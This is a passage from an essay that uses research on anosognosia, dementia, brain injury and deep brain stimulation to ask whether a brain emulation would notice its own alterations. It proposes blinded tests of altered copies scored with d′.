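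On one theory of anosognosia, the patient still intends to move the paralyzed arm and predicts that it will move, but the brain's comparison of predicted and actual movement fails to detect that the arm stayed still. The patient therefore experiences the predicted movement as real. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) reviews two experiments that support this theory. Garbarini and colleagues asked three blindfolded patients to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralyzed one at the same time. The lines became more oval, as they do when both hands really move, so the patients' brains were apparently still planning the circles. Fotopoulou's team placed a realistic false hand where the patient's own left hand might be. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that the motionless false hand had moved if they had intended to move it themselves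 than if they expected someone else to move it.

These results count against the older idea that the patients no longer form an intention to move and so have no prediction for the senses to contradict. But the failed comparison cannot be the whole explanation. It could explain why a patient says "I moved it just now," but not why she claims to have walked to the bathroom that morning or refuses to believe the doctors.

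Babinski suspected a simpler cause, the loss of the signal that would reveal the problem. Someone who can't feel where his arm is won't feel that it has failed to move. He might still see this, unless he also has spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of the body or of space, usually the left. Vocat and colleagues found that, at three days, patients who had lost more of their sense of limb position tended to be less aware of their weakness (a correlation of 0.62). Of the 18 patients with both severe position loss and severe neglect, 14 showed some unawareness, compared with 8 of 16 with only one of these deficits and 2 of 14 with neither.

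Yet eight patients who had no detectable sense of their arm's position on testing still knew that the arm was weak. One patient who denied his weakness could feel the position of his arm almost normally. Most patients who have both anosognosia and neglect continue to deny the weakness even when an examiner holds the arm up on their right, where they can see it. So a missing signal makes the error much more likely, but some patients receive the signal and still deny the weakness.

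*Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans of 95 stroke patients who were unaware of their paralysis with scans of 79 who were aware of it, and estimated which long-distance brain pathways each stroke had cut. Unawareness was associated with damage to three networks. One helps monitor movement, another is involved in memory, emotion and thinking about oneself, and the third directs attention to things that matter. Damage to any one network did not fully explain the unawareness, and the cut pathways and directly damaged areas together predicted it best.

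This makes sense of the other findings. A patient may have to detect that his arm didn't move, treat that as important, and revise a lifelong belief that he can move it. If he can do only the first, he may see his arm lying on the blanket and still say that it works. Pacella and colleagues studied only right-hemisphere strokes and inferred which connections were broken from the location of the damage, so their map is approximate. Still, researchers now widely agree that anosognosia results from damage to a network rather than a single spot.

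The remaining theory is that patients deny their paralysis because it is too painful to accept. Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives what the patients had been like before the stroke. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* reports that those who now denied their paralysis had also used denial more often to cope with earlier troubles. But the relatives may have remembered the past differently after watching the patient deny the obvious, and several later studies found no distinctive personality in such patients. Vocat and colleagues found no link with optimism or mood. People paralyzed by damage to nerves outside the brain have just as much to be upset about, yet they almost never deny their paralysis. Stimulating the balance organs of the inner ear can also stop the denial temporarily, which is hard to explain if denial serves only to protect the patient from distress.

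Emotion does have some effect. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014), researchers praised or criticized patients on an unrelated task to improve or worsen their mood. Only criticism made them more aware of their paralysis. If they were denying it to avoid distress, we would expect a worse mood to strengthen the denial. Motivation may well contribute in some patients, but the evidence that brain damage is the main cause is much stronger.

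### Knowledge that shows in behavior

Some patients say they can move but act as if they know they can't. They may stay in bed, or avoid tasks that need two hands. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who say they can wash a spoon with both hands but expect difficulty with a butcher's knife, and others who stop saying they can walk when they face a flight of stairs.

In 1996, Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran gave one such patient an excuse for being paralyzed. They told him that an injection would temporarily paralyze his left arm, but injected only salt water. He then reported that the arm was not moving and "seemed to want to do nothing." When they did the same to his healthy right arm, he was not fooled.

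Hidden knowledge can also affect reaction times. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes an experiment in which Nardone and colleagues asked patients to respond to a target while ignoring distracting words. Patients were slowed more than healthy people by words related to paralysis, but not by neutral words. It is unclear how many patients have such knowledge. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou cite one study that found it in six of seven patients and another that used a different kind of test and found it in five of twelve.

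Conversely, some patients admit that they are paralyzed and then try to get up and walk. An interviewer who heard only their answers would conclude that they understood their condition.

An emulated person might therefore sincerely report "no change" while showing signs that some part of the emulated brain has registered one. If an emulated Dave says he plays the piano as well as ever but always finds a reason not to play, his avoidance deserves more attention than his claim.

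### A normal person with a bad memory

*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a man called R. He is closer than most stroke patients to what an interviewer might meet in an altered emulation. In 1980 a viral infection destroyed large parts of his brain, including the areas for smell and taste and those needed to form lasting memories. He was 57 at the time of the study. His intelligence was normal, he told jokes suited to his audience, and most people who met him had no idea that anything was wrong.

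R could neither smell nor taste. When Philippi and colleagues asked whether either sense had changed since his illness, he said both were "quite close to normal." So they blindfolded him, held a lemon under his nose and told him to sniff. He said he didn't smell much and could not name it. When they took the blindfold off, he said he could smell the lemon. They asked why he had not smelled it before, and he replied, "I guess sight makes things easier." On another occasion, a researcher asked what he would think if told that he had lost both senses, and he said he wouldn't believe it.

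He did know that his memory was bad, though he understated how bad. When the interviewer asked what it was like to be him, he described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory" and added that he was diabetic.

Philippi and colleagues suggest why R noticed one loss and not the other. Someone with a heavy cold or an injured smell nerve still has the brain areas that process smells, and these can detect that nothing is coming in. R's infection destroyed the areas that would have detected the loss. This is a plausible guess, but R also had amnesia, so he could have discovered the loss many times and forgotten it each time. However, forgetting doesn't explain why he denied the loss seconds after failing the blindfold test.

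In the same interview, R agreed that there are things people don't know about themselves. Asked for examples, he laughed and said, "How can I tell you what I don't know?"

### Are these patients irrational?

There is some evidence for Chalmers's reply that such patients are not fully rational. Vocat and colleagues found that patients who were less aware of their paralysis were more often confused about where they were or what day it was, and did worse on a general test of mental functioning a week after the stroke. Nurses also reported more confabulation among them.

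But their thinking was not impaired in every respect. Unawareness was not linked to scores on a test of mental flexibility, in which patients sorted shapes by different rules, or to how many words they could produce in a minute. Patients estimated fairly accurately how many words they had produced, and none overrated what their good hand could do. At the three-day examination, though, 54% overrated how well they had just done on a task with the bad hand or both hands.

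Patients can also be right about one deficit and wrong about another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) summarizes a study of 57 people with recent right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew that one side of their body was weak but not that they were neglecting one side of space, and two were aware of the neglect but not the weakness. If these twelve had lost the ability to reason about themselves, they should have been wrong about both.

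Chalmers can accept all this, because his premise about rational people excludes anyone with a damaged cognitive mechanism, even one that deals with only one arm or one sense. He could also reply that some of these mistakes aren't about experience. Saying that an arm works is a claim about the arm. R may not have been entirely wrong about his experience. Philippi and colleagues think that seeing the lemon brought back memories of its scent, so he may have imagined a faint smell and mistaken it for a real one. Some patients with Anton syndrome might likewise be mistaking mental images for sight. They would then be right that they were having an experience but wrong about where it came from.

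The premise can therefore be kept, but it is less useful, because "rational" now has to mean that every mechanism for judging one's own experience is working, including the one for smell. An interviewer cannot establish that by having a sensible conversation. R could define free will and explain what compassion was, and only a blindfolded test with a lemon showed that he couldn't smell.

### Seeing oneself on video

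A doctor can sometimes correct the mistake by showing patients how they look to others. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou describe LM, a woman of 76 with a paralyzed left side, who said she could walk and clap and remembered washing and dressing herself on the ward. Her doctors had already brought her left arm over to her right side to show her, but this had not helped. Then they played her a 90-second video of herself answering questions about her paralysis. She immediately said she had not been very realistic, and she was still aware of the paralysis a month later. Her scores on tests of memory and reasoning had not changed, but her depression score had risen above average.

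In a video, the patient sees herself as another person would. She also isn't trying to move while she watches, so no prediction of movement competes with what she sees. Either difference from looking directly at her own arm might explain the recovery. Some patients who deny their own paralysis judge more accurately when a doctor asks how well someone else could manage in the same condition, which suggests that the outside view helps.

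Two later patients also became more aware after watching themselves on video. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* notes that one was 15 days past a stroke and the other 89, so rapid natural recovery is a less likely explanation for the second. The improvement did not automatically extend to everything the patients could no longer do. These are three cases, all with emotional support or conversation around the video, and nobody has shown how many patients would respond.

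The method would be easy to try on an emulated subject. Engineers could record the emulated Dave playing the piano and let him compare the recording with one from before the scan. This would work only for changes that a camera or microphone can pick up, and only if he could still hear the difference.

### Losses that people notice

Anosognosia is unusual. Even at three days, half of the patients whom Vocat and colleagues examined brought up the weakness themselves, and another 18% mentioned it when asked about the arm. At six months, nearly all of them mentioned it without being asked. People whose paralysis comes from damaged nerves outside the brain almost always know about it, and people generally notice when a cold takes away their sense of smell. R knew that his memory was poor, even though he couldn't remember most of the times it had failed him.

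Reports are therefore stronger evidence here than in the experiment with the swapped photographs. If an arm is as likely to be sound as paralyzed, and everyone with a sound arm says nothing is wrong, the three-day figures imply that a patient who doesn't complain when asked a general question has about a 67% chance of having a sound arm. The chance rises to about 76% if he also says the arm is fine when asked about it directly. In the photograph experiment, silence raised the chance that a photograph had not been swapped to only 57%.

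These percentages apply to strokes on one side of the brain, and the errors in a bad scan might be nothing like stroke damage. The comparison between nerve damage and brain damage may apply better to emulations. If the emulated Dave's simulated nose stopped working, he would probably complain, because with his brain intact he would still expect to smell things. If the scan had lost the brain areas that process smells, he might say, as R did, that his sense of smell was close to normal.

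## Whether people notice that their character has changed

A single test can show that an emulated person has lost his sense of smell, but not that he has become colder or more impulsive. A change like that appears only in how he usually behaves, and his family may notice it before he does. The closest human parallel to an altered emulation is a person whose character changes through disease or injury. Such people keep their names and most of their memories, and some insist that they haven't changed. To find out whether they are right, researchers usually give the same questionnaire to the patient and to an informant, a relative or friend who knows the patient well.

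### Patients whose families see a different person

Behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia damages the brain's frontal and temporal lobes and alters people's behavior, often before their memory noticeably fails. Saxon, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, interviewed the caregivers of 22 patients. Nearly all the patients had become apathetic, 91% had lost their manners, 91% had become less sympathetic, and most had become impulsive.

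The caregivers filled in a questionnaire about apathy, disinhibition (acting without restraint) and executive problems, such as trouble with planning. They rated the patient as they were before the illness and as they were now, and the difference measured how much the patient had changed. Fifteen patients also rated themselves, as did eight from a separate group who had both dementia and motor neuron disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. The table gives the median change, and higher numbers mean a greater change for the worse.

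| | Dementia only: patients | Dementia only: informants | With motor neuron disease: patients | With motor neuron disease: informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy | 1 | 38 | 9 | 26.5 |
| Disinhibition | 0 | 19 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Executive problems | 8 | 41 | 8 | 14 |

The typical patient with dementia alone reported almost no change in apathy or restraint, while informants reported a very large change. At least one patient, however, put the increase in apathy as high as 29. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant in patients who also had motor neuron disease. But there were only eight of these patients, and their informants had seen less change, so the patients had less to overlook.

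The informants were probably nearer the truth. Patients who had only dementia recognized the emotion in a median of 31 photographs of faces, compared with 51 for healthy people. They also did much worse on a test of holding back an obvious answer. These tests don't measure character, but the results fit the families' reports of lost sympathy and restraint. However, doctors diagnose this disease partly from what families tell them. People whose families had noticed nothing would rarely have entered the study, so the informants' scores were bound to be high. This doesn't explain why the patients' own scores were so low.

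### A self-image that is out of date

A patient who misjudges his own character might be answering at random, flattering himself, or describing the person he used to be. Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (2005). They asked 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people to describe their present personality on eight traits. A close relative described each participant twice, as they were now and as they had been before the illness (or, for healthy participants, before retirement or five years earlier).

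The next table shows how far the frontotemporal patients' descriptions of themselves differed, on average, from each of the relatives' descriptions. Ten points is one standard deviation in the general population, and a minus sign means patients gave themselves a lower score than their relatives did.

| Trait | Difference from relatives' view of the patient now | Difference from relatives' view of the patient before the illness |
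|---|---|---|
| Aloof | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Outgoing | +18.8 | −2.6 |
| Unsure of oneself | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Warm | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| Dominant | +8.9 | −7.1 |

On all six of these traits, the patients' self-descriptions were closer to their former selves than to their current ones, though only barely on dominance. On the other two, arrogance and modesty, their self-descriptions fitted both about equally well. The patients were most wrong about how aloof they were, which was also the trait on which their relatives had seen the greatest change.

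Alzheimer's patients' descriptions of themselves were partly out of date. On four traits, including how outgoing they were, they described their former selves. But they had become much less dominant, by about 17 points, and their self-descriptions largely reflected this. The healthy people's self-descriptions never matched their past selves better than their present ones. This is weak evidence that they knew themselves well, because they had changed so little that descriptions of their past and present selves were almost the same.

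Rankin and colleagues conclude that the frontotemporal patients had kept a fixed image of themselves, formed while they could still judge themselves properly. A person has a general belief about whether he is kind, built up over years, which he normally revises when he notices himself behaving differently or when other people complain. If disease damages his ability to revise it, the belief may stay the same after the behavior it described has disappeared. *Self-awareness in Dementia*, a review, describes a compatible pattern in Alzheimer's disease, where general knowledge about oneself tends to persist while the sense of reliving past events fades.

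Random answering would not have matched the relatives' description of the past so closely. Flattery is harder to rule out, because the former self was also the more attractive one. The patients rated themselves slightly warmer than their relatives remembered them, though less dominant. The researchers also used diagnostic criteria that counted loss of insight as a core feature of the disease, so they had partly selected the patients for the trait they were studying. And the relatives described the former self from memory, which years of living with the illness might have led them to remember more favorably.

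The preserved self-image may also be less detailed than a healthy one. *Who am I?* (El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière, 2022) reports that patients with this dementia completed fewer sentences beginning "I am" than healthy people did. Perhaps they had less to say about themselves, but apathetic patients might produce fewer sentences about anything. A questionnaire supplies the adjectives, so it could make a diminished self-image look more complete than it is.

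An emulated person would wake up with a self-image formed by the original's life. Suppose a faulty scan has made the emulated Dave cold but preserved his belief that he is affectionate. If an engineer asks him on the first day whether he is affectionate, he will say yes, which is true only of the original. Even if he can revise the belief normally, he has not yet seen himself behave coldly. Linssen and Koene's advice to test an emulation immediately, before its new life changes it, therefore has a drawback for questions about character. The emulated Dave's answers would be more informative after a few months with other people, but by then any coldness might be a reaction to his circumstances.

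Comparing his answers with a personality questionnaire that Dave completed before the scan would make matters worse. The two sets would agree almost perfectly, which would show only that the scan had copied Dave's opinion of himself, but the engineers might take it as proof that his character had survived.

These patients don't refute Chalmers's claim that rational people can judge the experiences they are attending to. "I am a warm person" is a generalization about years of behavior and feeling, and the disease has also damaged the patients' judgment. But people asking whether Dave is still himself will care about his warmth at least as much as about how red an apple looks to him.

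### After a head injury

A scan would happen on a particular day, like a head injury and unlike dementia, which develops gradually. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (Burns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies and gives widely varying estimates of how often injury changes character. Nine studies that defined personality change broadly gave a combined rate of 68.1%. Removing one unusual study raised it to 73.7%, while correcting for small studies with low rates that had probably gone unpublished lowered it to 42.5%, with a margin of error from 22% to 66%. The rate for a diagnosed personality disorder varied less, at just under 30%. Burns and colleagues suggest that between a third and a half of patients change.

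Part of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as personality. Irritability was the most common sign, but some studies included depression, fatigue or addiction. Ordinary personality questionnaires may miss the change. Two studies that used a standard questionnaire found few changes in the first year after injury. If that is because the questionnaire was not sensitive enough, an altered emulation could pass it too.

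Many injured people notice that they have changed. In one small five-year study of severely injured patients in the review, 69% of the patients and 80% of the relatives said that the patient's personality was different. But the two groups hardly agreed on which traits had changed, except that the patient had become less excitable. The patient or the relative may be right that something is different but wrong about what it is, or each may be noticing something the other has missed. A vague complaint from an emulated person, such as "I'm not quite myself", could therefore be a useful warning even if their explanation of it was mistaken.

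### Before and after brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation allows a more direct comparison, because doctors can question people before and after a planned change to the brain. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses, most often to relieve the stiffness, slowness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. Researchers have long debated whether the treatment also changes personality. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) notes that the field lacks randomized trials, which makes it hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease or of changes in medication.

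Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave patients and relatives a questionnaire about impulsiveness before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. Seventeen relatives reported that the patients had become more likely to act without thinking ahead. The self-ratings of twenty patients rose by less than half as much, an increase that could easily have been chance.

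This is only weak evidence of another case in which relatives noticed what patients missed. The patients' scores moved in the same direction as the relatives', and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly overall. Pham and colleagues also made many comparisons without adjusting for the number, so one positive result might be due to chance. On a different questionnaire, the patients reported that they had become less persistent, so they noticed at least one change.

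Families in a larger study also reported a change for the worse, though this evidence is weak too. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (Levy, Zurawel and colleagues, 2023) followed 48 patients for more than a year. Families' ratings on a scale of behavior linked to the frontal lobes worsened by an average of 11.7 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

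Other patients and their relatives have largely agreed about what changed. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025), 17 patients and their relatives looked back and said which traits had changed since stimulation began. Twelve patients and 13 relatives said the patient had become less outgoing, and most people in both groups thought the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. But they disagreed about agreeableness, which covers kindness and trust. Eight patients thought theirs had increased, while seven relatives thought it had decreased. Vanity alone is a poor explanation for the disagreement, since these patients were willing to report other unflattering changes. Perhaps a person has more trouble judging how he treats others because much of the evidence is in how they feel afterward. The relatives could also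 have been wrong, since nobody had rated the patients' agreeableness before the surgery for comparison.

Sometimes patients and the people close to them both see an improvement. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 49 patients who named the characteristics they most feared losing. Both they and their care partners later rated those characteristics as stronger than before. In interviews described in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, some people felt that stimulation had brought back the person they knew before the disease. This kind of improvement could confuse an assessment of an emulation. If Dave was ill and withdrawn when engineers scanned him, and his emulation is cheerful, his sister may say that he is himself again. She would be comparing the emulation with Dave before his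 illness, but the engineers need to know whether it matches Dave at the time of the scan.

### When the injured person reports more problems than the family

Patients don't always understate their problems. Barrett, McLellan and McKinlay (2013), in *Self versus Family Ratings of the Frontal Systems Behaviour Scale*, studied young adults in New Zealand about ten years after a childhood injury. They used the same questionnaire as Saxon and colleagues but asked only about present behavior. On this scale, 50 is average and higher scores mean more problems.

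| Childhood injury | Own rating | Family's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe brain injury | 62.6 | 51.4 | 11.2 |
| Mild brain injury | 67.2 | 45.2 | 22.0 |
| Broken arm or leg | 55.2 | 42.0 | 13.2 |

The survivors rated themselves more harshly than their families did, but so did people who had only broken a limb. This gap may be normal for young adults, so it doesn't by itself support Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that the survivors knew more about their difficulties than their families did. If anything, the gap was slightly smaller than normal for those with serious brain injuries.

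Tests of planning and reasoning provide better support. People who reported more executive problems did worse on these tests (a correlation of −0.50), while their families' ratings had no reliable connection with the results. So the self-ratings contained information that the families' ratings lacked. However, fewer than half of the families returned the questionnaire, and people injured as children had no adult character from before the injury to compare with. They reported their present difficulties, which is easier than reporting whether they had changed.

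Soendergaard, Siert and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Neurobehavioral Disabilities Among Severe Brain Injury Survivors*, compared reports from 31 Danish survivors with reports from people close to them, on average about a year and a half after the injury. The survivors reported more trouble with aggression, particularly irritability, and with communication than their relatives and friends did. The relatives and friends reported more trouble with thinking, particularly planning and organizing. Both may have been right, since a man can be angry without letting his wife see it, or struggle to find a word in a conversation that sounds normal to her, and she may notice before he does that he has forgotten to pay the bills. The differences were modest, though, and the study left out patients too severely disabled to fill in the form, who might also have been the least aware of their problems.

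Another Danish study, *Psychological Outcome in Young Survivors of Severe TBI* (Doser, Poulsen and Norup, 2015), compared 20 young survivors with people close to them, nearly all parents, and found no significant difference between the two groups' average ratings on any scale. The full group of 36 survivors reported more problems than the general population in three areas, while the 20 informants did so in only one. This contrast may not mean that the survivors were more aware of their problems, because small differences are easier to detect in a larger group.

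Brain damage therefore doesn't always make people overrate themselves. The young survivors had years to learn from failures and other people's reactions, and their injuries were not getting worse. Frontotemporal dementia keeps destroying the parts of the brain that a patient probably needs for learning about himself. An altered emulation might resemble either kind of patient, depending on what the scan had damaged.

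### How informants go wrong

An informant has to infer what someone feels from what they do. In Doser and colleagues' study, survivors and informants agreed closely about physical complaints (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and fairly well about aggressive behavior (0.73). They agreed much less about disturbed thoughts (0.37) and hardly at all about personal strengths (0.10). A sister could therefore be good at judging whether the emulated Dave shouts at people but poor at judging whether he has become secretly miserable.

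Informants' own circumstances also affect their ratings. Soendergaard and colleagues expected people who lived with a survivor to report more problems than people who lived elsewhere, because they would see more of them. Instead, the people who lived with a survivor reported better social behavior and less aggression. They might have been denying the problems or seeing progress that others missed. The most difficult survivors may also have been less likely to have anyone living with them. The researchers add that stress can distort a relative's judgment.

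In all these studies, the informants also knew that the patient had a disease, an injury or electrodes in the brain. Someone who expects surgery to change her husband may treat an ordinary bad mood as a symptom. The family of an emulated person would know that he is an emulation, which is far stranger. A sister who thinks that machines cannot love may find him cold whatever he does, and one who has just buried her brother may badly want to find nothing wrong.

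Still, informants often notice real changes. *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, a review of research on people with early memory problems, describes several studies in which a larger gap between patients' and informants' ratings predicted who would later develop dementia. The ratings covered memory and thinking rather than character, and not every study found the link. But if informants had only been exaggerating, their disagreement with patients should not have predicted dementia.

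Engineers could reduce some of these errors by having Dave and several people who know him rate his character before the scan. If he and his sister already disagree about his temper, the same disagreement afterward isn't evidence against the emulation. Engineers should worry if people who used to agree with Dave about his character no longer agree with his emulation about it.

### Healthy people who get used to a change

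People with undamaged brains can also miss a change in themselves if it builds up slowly. Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost* describes an experiment, published by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues in 2003, in which 48 volunteers aged 21 to 38 slept eight, six or four hours a night for two weeks, or went without sleep for three days. Those who slept six hours or less kept getting worse at mental tests, until some of their deficits were as large as after two nights without sleep. Yet judging by their ratings of their own sleepiness, they were largely unaware of the decline.

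The timing of the ratings suggests why. According to *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness*, people in such experiments typically feel much sleepier after the first short night, but only a little sleepier as the short nights continue. They may be comparing each day with the one before and forgetting how they felt when rested. People do notice some effects of lost sleep. The young adults in *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* became more impulsive and less cheerful, and they knew they were performing worse on a test of attention. The study suggests this awareness may fade as short nights accumulate.

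Sleepiness isn't character, but the same thing could happen to an emulation that drifted slowly after it was switched on, perhaps because small errors in its simulated hormones added up. The emulated Dave might feel the same each day as he had the day before, yet end up very different from the man who went to the clinic. A fault in the scan would be present from the start, so he would have no gradual change to get used to. But he could compare himself only with Dave's memories, because he would have had no days of his own before the fault.

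### Rebuilding a former self from the present one

Healthy people often get those comparisons wrong because of how they remember themselves. In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people infer what they used to be like by starting from what they are like now and adjusting for whether they think they would have changed. Someone who believes a trait is stable will remember having always had it. The students who changed their minds about busing and thought they had never held any other view made this kind of mistake.

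The same process can make people remember changes that never happened. In an experiment by Ross and Michael Conway, students who wanted to improve their study skills rated them, then either took a study-skills course or went on a waiting list. The course did not improve their grades. But when the researchers later asked the students to recall their original ratings, those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had. Remembering themselves as worse allowed them to believe that the course had worked.

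Dave's emulation could make both mistakes when remembering what Dave was like. If Dave believed that a scan preserves everything, his emulation may assume that he always felt as it feels now. If he hoped that being emulated would make him calmer, his emulation may remember him as more anxious than he was and report an improvement that didn't occur. Relatives can make these mistakes too, which is another reason to distrust descriptions of a person's earlier character that are given only after the change.

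Ross's theory attributes a false "I haven't changed" to a mistake about the past, which is the mistake the busing students made. An outdated self-image is a mistake about the present, and the patients with frontotemporal dementia made it even though they were roughly right about the past. A questionnaire from before the scan would expose only the students' kind of mistake. Somebody would have to watch how the emulated Dave behaves to catch the patients' kind.

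## What an altered emulation would notice, and how to measure it

Nobody has put a known fault into a human emulation and asked the subject what had changed. Any ranking of faults by how easily the subject would notice them is therefore inferred from what patients and healthy people notice. The ranking below runs from easiest to hardest to notice and compares faults of similar size, since a large loss of one kind may be more obvious than a small loss of another.

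### From a clumsy hand to weaker feelings

A subject should be best at noticing a local loss that leaves self-monitoring intact. Suppose a fault has made the emulated Dave's right hand clumsy. When he plays the piano, he still expects the right notes but hears wrong ones, and he remembers playing better. Stroke patients who know about their paralysis are in much the same position. Dave could make a specific complaint, and engineers could check it.

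Missing memories are harder to notice, because nothing marks where a memory used to be. If the scan lost a week in Lisbon, Dave won't find the gap by searching his memory. He may discover it when a friend mentions the trip, or when he wonders why he knows the Lisbon trams so well, but even then he could blame ordinary forgetting. Asking him about events he listed before the scan would therefore reveal much more than asking whether anything is missing.

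If the damage includes the systems that monitor the lost ability, reminders may not work either. A photograph would probably convince Dave that he had been to Lisbon, but R, who had lost his sense of smell, made an excuse even when he couldn't smell a lemon under his nose.

A uniform shift, such as one that weakens every emotion equally, may be the hardest fault to notice. If Dave enjoyed only music less, he could compare it with food or friendship, but a uniform shift leaves no such contrast. It may also weaken the emotions he feels when he remembers the past, so comparing the present with his memories may not reveal the change either.

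This last placement has the weakest support. It assumes that remembering a feeling partly re-creates it with the same machinery, as van Heuveln and colleagues argued for color. If people also store a separate record of how strong a feeling was, Dave might notice that the remembered feeling doesn't match the record. A uniform shift would leave his reasoning intact, so he could accept test results showing that he had changed, whereas a patient with damaged self-monitoring might reject them.

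### Complaints from a faithful copy

An emulated subject might also say that it feels different even though nothing is wrong with the brain model, for example because its simulated body has a crude sense of touch or no heartbeat. Dave would presumably complain too if surgeons could connect his own brain to that body. The complaint may be true, but it would not indicate a fault in the emulated brain.

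Linssen and Koene advise testing straight after the procedure. This would leave less time for a new life to change the person, but it would not make the body feel less strange, and that strangeness might be greatest on the first day.

Expecting a change can be enough to make people report one. In *Effects of online and offline trigeminal nerve stimulation on visuomotor learning*, some participants wore equipment for stimulating a nerve in the face but received no current. In one experiment, 5 of 21 said they had felt stimulation, and in another, 8 of 21 did. An emulated person, who would know that something far more drastic had happened, might be at least as suggestible.

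### Counting hits and false alarms

Engineers could measure both kinds of error by making copies of one emulation and altering some of them in known ways. All the copies would have the same kind of body and the same amount of time to get used to it. The engineers would tell each copy that it might have been altered, but neither the copies nor the interviewers would know which ones had been, because an interviewer who knew could give it away.

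The copies would have to differ slightly. Without random noise in the simulation, 100 unaltered copies asked the same questions would give the same answers and provide no more evidence than one copy. Engineers could vary the noise, or copy the emulation on different days. Even then, the results would show only how well Dave notices changes, and other people might be better or worse at it.

Suppose that 30 of 100 altered copies report a change, and so do 10 of 100 unaltered ones. The hit rate, H, is 0.30 and the false-alarm rate, F, is 0.10. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

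d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Thirty percent of the curve lies below −0.52 and 10% lies below −1.28, so d′ is −0.52 − (−1.28), or about 0.76.

The measure assumes that subjects vary in how different they feel, and that each complains if this feeling exceeds a threshold. A d′ of 0.76 means that the feeling is, on average, 0.76 standard deviations stronger in altered copies than in unaltered ones. If subjects set their threshold halfway between the two averages, they would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 100 copies in each group, the true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2.

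A high hit rate alone doesn't show that a subject can detect alterations. As Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a subject that always reports a change catches every alteration but has a d′ of 0, because it also reports a change whenever nothing was altered.

d′ is also not enough by itself, because two groups that are equally able to notice a change may differ in how readily they report one. If 78 altered copies and 50 unaltered ones reported a change, d′ would still be about 0.77. The table shows how far an answer could then be trusted, assuming that, before anyone asks, an emulation is as likely to be altered as not.

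| | 30 altered and 10 unaltered copies complain | 78 altered and 50 unaltered copies complain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a copy is altered if it reports a change | 75% | 61% |
| Chance that a copy is unaltered if it reports none | 56% | 69% |

Engineers should also count each kind of alteration separately. The 100 altered copies might consist of 25 with a clumsy hand, 25 with missing memories, 25 with damaged self-monitoring and 25 with weakened emotions. If 20, 6, 2 and 2 of them complain, the total is still 30. But the last two groups would complain no more often than unaltered copies do, so their reports would not help detect those faults.

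Ferrara's method suggests two more precautions. One is to have an outsider read the subject's remarks and guess whether someone altered the subject. If the outsider does as well as the subject, the subject may only be noticing its own odd remarks. The other is to ask how confident the subject is. One language model gave the same answer to every yes-or-no question about whether something had changed, but was noticeably less confident when something had.

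### What patients report when doctors stimulate the brain

The nearest human equivalent is electrical brain stimulation in people with epilepsy who already have electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. Doctors pass a small current between two neighboring electrode contacts, usually for a second or two, and ask what the patient feels. In sham trials, they follow the same steps without the current.

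*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes 660 such sites in 63 patients. All were in the cingulate cortex and precuneus, areas on the inner surfaces of the brain's two halves that contribute to awareness of the body. Patients reported something when stimulated at a little over a third of the sites. Some felt a change in one part of the body, while others felt that they were floating or had a sense of foreboding. Patients reported something in only 3 of 1,837 sham trials.

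A d′ can't be calculated from these figures, because one is a share of sites and the other a share of trials. The researchers also counted a site only if the report recurred when they repeated the stimulation and grew stronger with the current. But the figures show that people can report some direct changes to their brains with very few false alarms.

The wording of the question probably matters. *Transcranial direct current stimulation for post-COVID fatigue* describes a trial of weak stimulation through the scalp in which participants had to say whether they thought the current was real. After the first session, 15 of the 23 people who had received it said yes, as did 16 of the 24 who had not, so d′ was about zero. The researchers wanted this result because it meant that patients couldn't tell which treatment they were getting. The epilepsy patients only had to describe what they felt,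 and could say that they felt nothing.

Many of the sites that doctors stimulated in the epilepsy studies were silent, meaning that patients reported nothing. Some were only millimeters from sites that produced clear sensations, and the currents used at the two kinds of site did not differ significantly. Lyu and colleagues found that silent sites tended to have weaker connections to the posterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain that processes pain, temperature and touch. If they are right, whether a person can report a disturbance depends partly on where in the brain its effects travel.

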